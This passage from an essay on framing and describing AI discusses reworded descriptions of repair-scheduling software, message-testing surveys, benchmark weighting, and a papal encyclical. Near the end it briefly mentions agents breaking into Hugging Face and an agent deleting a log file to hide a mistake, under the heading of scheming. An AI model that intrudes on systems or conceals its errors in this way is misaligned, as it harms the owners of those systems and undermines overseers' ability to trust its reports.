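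> Our repairs staff now use a probabilistic, unverified software manipulator. It takes tenants' messages as text input and outputs a list of requests in order of urgency, which staff use to schedule visits. The output matched our benchmark's answers 94% of the time, and undesirable output is rare.

The revised sentence about scheduling mentions people instead of Clara, so the writer has to find out whether any employee looks at the list. If the software sends it straight to contractors, the writer can't honestly say that staff use it.

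Few tenants will know what a "software manipulator" is, and "unverified" may be false, since the department may have checked the software thoroughly. "Undesirable output" is vaguer than "hallucination" because it covers a rude reply as well as an invented address. Bender and Inie admit that some of their phrases are long and clunky, but they don't think it's bad if writers have to stop and think. They are not really aiming for neutrality, since they also like the "suitably gross acronym" that their term for an agent produces, PUSM.

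The table of literal descriptions by LaCroix and colleagues gives a very different result:

> Our new repairs system is a model wrapped in a control loop with memory, tools and a task-selection policy. It ranks tenants' requests by multi-step pattern completion over learned representations. It scored 94% on our benchmark, and its output rarely diverges from the training distribution.

An auditor learns from this description that the system has memory and can use other software, so she can ask what it stores and which programs it controls. It would tell a tenant almost nothing, and no person appears in the text. LaCroix and colleagues offer the table as an aid, not a set of rules. Its phrases would work better among engineers than in a press briefing.

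Both rewrites keep the 94% without saying what it is for. A plainer version would do more for the tenant:

> The housing department now uses software to set the order of repair visits, so that tenants without heat or water get help first. The software ranks tenants' messages and sends the list to contractors. No employee checks the list. In a test on 500 past requests, the software marked 38 of the 50 emergencies as urgent and the other 12 as routine. The head of repairs is responsible for the list, and tenants who have no heat can call her office.

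These figures are consistent with the original score. If the software also marked 18 routine requests as urgent, it made 30 mistakes in 500 requests, so its accuracy was 94%. The benchmark gives the same weight to a dripping tap marked urgent as to a flooded flat marked routine.

### A procedure for writers

The plain version follows the first three of these steps:

1. Say what the system does, who uses it and for what.
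2. Name the people responsible.
3. State the purpose before the score.
4. Set a second frame beside the first.
5. Test the text on readers.

The first step is close to what Bender and Inie (2026) recommend in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*. They suggest writing what a model is "good for" instead of what it is "good at", because "good at" implies that the model has skills. Downes (2026), a Canadian writer on online learning, thinks the difference is small. He doubts that human-sounding words fool anyone, since people talk the same way about pets and appliances. The experiment by Hou and colleagues, in which such words hardly changed readers' opinions, supports his view. Writers therefore don't need to replace every verb that usually describes people.

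The better reason for the first step is that it gives readers information. *On the Speculative Terminology Surrounding AI* objects to saying that AI "recognizes" a face, and explains that the program compares pixels with a reference set and returns the most probable match. A police officer who reads "most probable" has a reason to look for other evidence before arresting anyone. The essay acknowledges that "crunching numbers", its own phrase for what computers do, is also a metaphor.

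Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* says that readers told that a system "decided" something are less sure whom to hold responsible than readers told that a company configured, tested and deployed it. Hou and colleagues found no such effect on blame, but a tenant without heat still needs to know whom to contact and how. If several people were involved in the system, the most useful one to name is whoever can change the result.

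An official can apply the third step before any vendor quotes a score. If the tender requires the software to mark no more than one emergency in 50 as routine, a vendor who quotes 94% accuracy hasn't yet shown that the software qualifies. The official also has a standard to check the score against later, which makes value capture less likely.

The fourth step is to include a second frame, so that the first doesn't narrow the debate. The department presents late repairs as a problem of which jobs are done first. But if it employs four plumbers who each finish five jobs a day, they finish 20 jobs a day in any order, and the software can move one tenant forward only by moving others back. Presenting late repairs as a shortage of plumbers makes hiring an option again. A journalist can include this frame without endorsing it, for example by reporting the number of plumbers next to the cost of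 the software. The second frame should be one that someone affected holds and that some facts support.

As a last step, a writer could show the draft to ten tenants and ask what the software does, who checks it, and what they would do if nobody came to do a repair. Asking what else the department could do about late repairs would show whether the draft had narrowed their view. Ten people are enough to catch a common misreading. If 30% of tenants would misunderstand a sentence, the chance that at least one of the ten will is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. But ten tenants are far too few to show that one draft is more persuasive than another.

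### What FrameWorks tested

*Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), a guide for campaigners by the FrameWorks Institute, an American think tank, recommends defining AI as a computer process that finds patterns in large amounts of data, explaining how people are involved at every stage, and presenting AI as a matter of power and justice. It also proposes two metaphors for bias, that AI "echoes" the biases in its data and that it "amplifies" them.

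The evidence includes three survey experiments with 7,867 American adults, which FrameWorks Institute describes in a methods supplement published in May 2026. Some participants read one of 32 short messages and others read none. They then answered questions about bias in AI, common misconceptions, policies, the importance of the issue, and whether government, companies or society could reduce bias. The supplement gives these effects:

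| Message | Belief | Change from the control group |
|---|---|---|
| AI echoes society's biases | Biased generative AI causes harm | +1.8%, not significant |
| AI echoes the interests of the powerful | Biased generative AI causes harm | +6.5% |
| AI amplifies bias | AI is unbiased | −4.0% |
| AI amplifies bias | Biased AI causes harm | +3.6%, marginal |
| People are involved at every stage (two versions) | AI doesn't need humans | −4.4% and −6.2% |

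The echo metaphor had little effect until the researchers added an argument about power. That fits the other experiments on AI, in which arguments mattered more than vocabulary. Defining AI as pattern-finding also wasn't enough to make people see that it can be biased. Adding that AI isn't conscious calmed fears of a takeover, but the FrameWorks Institute warns that this may also make AI seem objective and free of error.

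The researchers also tried comparing AI to steroids, a telescope, a rigged game and data mining. The guide recommends none of these, but the supplement gives no results for them, so they may have failed or just done slightly less well. The supplement also mentions no adjustment for the number of tests, although 32 messages and five sets of questions make at least 160, enough to produce about eight false positives.

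The most important omission is the messages' effect on support for policy. Participants said whether they supported measures such as a right to sue companies whose AI causes harm, but the published effects are all on beliefs about AI. A campaigner who wants a law can't tell from these figures whether the messages would help to pass it.

The surveys are also old. They ran from July 2022 to March 2023, so the first began before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The researchers classed the belief that AI "can do everything it needs without humans" as a misconception. Companies now sell agents that work for hours without supervision, so a participant would have more reason to agree with that statement today. The researchers interviewed another 50 people in August 2024, but interviews can't replace the experiments.

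### Everyday harms against extinction

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages for a different purpose. Trippenbach and Scala work at the Seismic Foundation, which wants the public to demand action on AI risks. In October 2025 they surveyed 1,063 Americans about 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, choosing the most and least compelling of four randomly picked messages each time. This method, called maximum difference scaling, forces people to choose between messages, whereas a rating scale lets them give every message a high mark.

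Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Extinction came last, and inequality and mental health also did poorly. The mental health result depended heavily on one message, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real. Without that message, people picked mental health as best about as often as worst.

The survey had no control group, so the ranking can't show that any message would move people to act. One of the 18 messages would have come first even if none of them had any effect. Trippenbach and colleagues report from their focus groups that people care deeply about jobs but rarely connect their own job to politics, and tend to think it is up to them to retrain. The best-ranked theme may therefore produce fewer petitions than its score suggests. According to the abstract, extinction did worst "across all demographics", but in the article's results it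 came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. The survey also took place almost a year before the safety incidents and resignations that dominated discussion of AI in September 2026, so a warning about losing control of AI may sound less abstract now.

The two organisations' advice conflicts on inequality. FrameWorks recommends talking about unequal power, while Seismic's respondents found messages about inequality among the least compelling. Both could be right, since people can learn from a message they don't find compelling. Both organisations are open about their aims. FrameWorks wants people to see AI as a question of social justice and to support regulation, and Seismic wants them to mobilise. A newspaper or ministry with other aims shouldn't treat either guide as neutral advice on clear writing.

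### Measures that start from what people want

Choosing better words won't help much if the only available number measures the wrong thing. Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, ask how much each question in a benchmark should count, given that AI laboratories will work hardest on whatever counts most. In the simplest version of their model, the best weight for a task is

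weight = w × x ÷ (x + rs)

Here w is how much society values progress on the task, x is how easily a laboratory can improve at it, s is how much the score varies by chance, and r is how much the laboratory dislikes risk. Suppose society values mathematics and care tasks equally and a laboratory can improve at both equally easily, with w = 1 and x = 4. If rs is 1 for mathematics but 12 for care, because care is much harder to measure reliably, mathematics gets a weight of 0.8 and care only 0.25. Even a designer who cares equally about both would give the noisier task less weight, because a cautious laboratory is reluctant to invest in a score that depends on luck. Part of the tilt towards mathematics could therefore remain even if nobody had confused test scores with intelligence, though more reliable tests of care would reduce it.

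To estimate w, Haupt and colleagues used a survey that asked 1,500 workers which tasks they wanted AI to take over and where they wanted people to stay involved. For every mathematics test they examined, some other test came closer to what workers wanted. They acknowledge that workers' wishes leave out consumers, students, science and safety. For example, a proof that helps physicists may be very valuable even if no office worker asked for it.

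Other projects let citizens help write tests for AI systems. According to *Democracy and AI*, the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project's review of its work in 2025, about 1,000 American liberals, moderates and conservatives discussed what would make an AI system politically unbiased. They produced 400 prompts and 107 criteria, with more than 70% agreement across the political groups. In Sri Lanka, the organisation and local groups tested models on practical questions before the 2025 local elections, and most models gave generic, irrelevant answers. In India, workers wrote and judged more than 25,000 questions in 11 languages about health care, farming, education and law.

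These tests assess AI for purposes that a mathematics contest can't, as Kevin Frazier's proposed benchmark would for eye disease. A health ministry choosing a chatbot for rural clinics would find the Indian project far more useful than a general knowledge score. However, the evidence of success comes from the organisation's own review, and its partners include Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft Research. Companies are more likely to use the results if they are partners, but they also get a chance to influence which questions people discuss. Citizens who work out how a chatbot should answer political questions may never consider whether it should answer them at all. Goodhart's law will also apply to the 107 criteria once developers train their models to meet them.

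### Purposes without a score

Another approach is to describe what technology is for before deciding how to measure it. *Magnifica Humanitas* (Leo XIV, 2026), an encyclical, or papal letter on Catholic teaching, addresses "safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence". This wording makes the human person the subject and treats AI as the circumstance. The introduction has sections called "Building for the common good" and "Remaining human". It is not obvious how a benchmark could score either purpose.

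According to the Vatican's release notice, *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), the pope signed the encyclical on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's letter on the condition of industrial workers. Leo XIII argued that a wage should be enough to support a frugal worker, even if a desperate one had agreed to less. He didn't name a sum. Unions and legislators could argue about the figure for each place and time, and anyone could use the purpose to criticise a figure that was too low. Starting with the purpose would also work for the housing department, which could first decide that a tenant in trouble must be able to reach a person, and then count how many do.

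General purposes are easy to agree with, and a company can also say that it builds for the common good. OpenAI already uses the phrase "broad benefit". The encyclical also rests on religious premises that many officials don't share and couldn't cite as grounds for a public decision. But someone who rejects the theology can still ask what a proposed system would do for the people it affects. Leo XIV calls his church's social teaching "a shared discernment", which suggests that answering that question takes more than one person.

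### Reframing as persuasion

People who replace a company's words are also trying to influence readers, and some openly acknowledge it. Glessmer (2026), who writes about university teaching, decided to say "AI products" instead of "AI tools" to emphasize that companies sell them for profit. The term is accurate for a paid chatbot but misleading for a program that a university gives away. Since every text has a frame, it is fair to expect writers to choose a true one and be willing to tell readers why.

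Seismic's strategy raises a problem on the second count. Trippenbach and colleagues take the risk of extinction seriously, but they advise campaigners to talk about jobs and children. A father who signs a petition to protect his daughter from a chatbot may not know that the organisers are mainly worried about something else. In their defence, people often support the same law for different reasons, and compulsory testing before release might both protect children and reduce the risk of catastrophe. This defence is weaker if the father would oppose the organisers' other intended uses of the law. It also doesn't cover the strategy's advice on evidence. Trippenbach and colleagues explain that people who hear about a teenager's suicide may think such deaths are more common than they are, then recommend vivid stories "regardless of how common they may be". A campaigner could tell the same story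 and include the best available estimate of how often such deaths happen.

One of FrameWorks's sample messages has a problem with accuracy. It says that American health insurers treat low past spending on a patient as a sign of *high* risk and then deny care. In the best-known real case, which Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues described in 2019, a widely used program instead treated low spending as a sign of good health. Black patients, on whom less money had been spent, therefore seemed healthier than they were and missed out on extra help. Black patients get less care in both versions, but an official who believed the sample message would look for the wrong fault.

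Language that plays down AI can also hide what a system can do. Consciousness has little to do with the danger that AI might "take over," but FrameWorks Institute counts it as a success that people who feared this seemed reassured to learn that AI isn't conscious. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the damage didn't depend on whether the agents experienced anything.

The entry for "scheming" in the table by LaCroix and colleagues is "goal-conditioned text produced under certain prompts or incentives". That may be adequate for a chatbot that writes about deceiving its developer, but not for an agent that deletes a log file to hide a mistake, because it leaves out the important part, the deletion. The term "good for" has a similar gap, because safety testers need to know whether a model could help someone make a weapon, even if nobody has yet used it for that.

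The best way to answer this objection is to describe more fully what the system can do. A hospital that buys a "conversation simulator" might not expect the program to alter anything, and one that buys an "agent" might expect it to show judgement. A description such as "It can read and change patients' records, and nobody approves each change" makes the risk clearer than either term.
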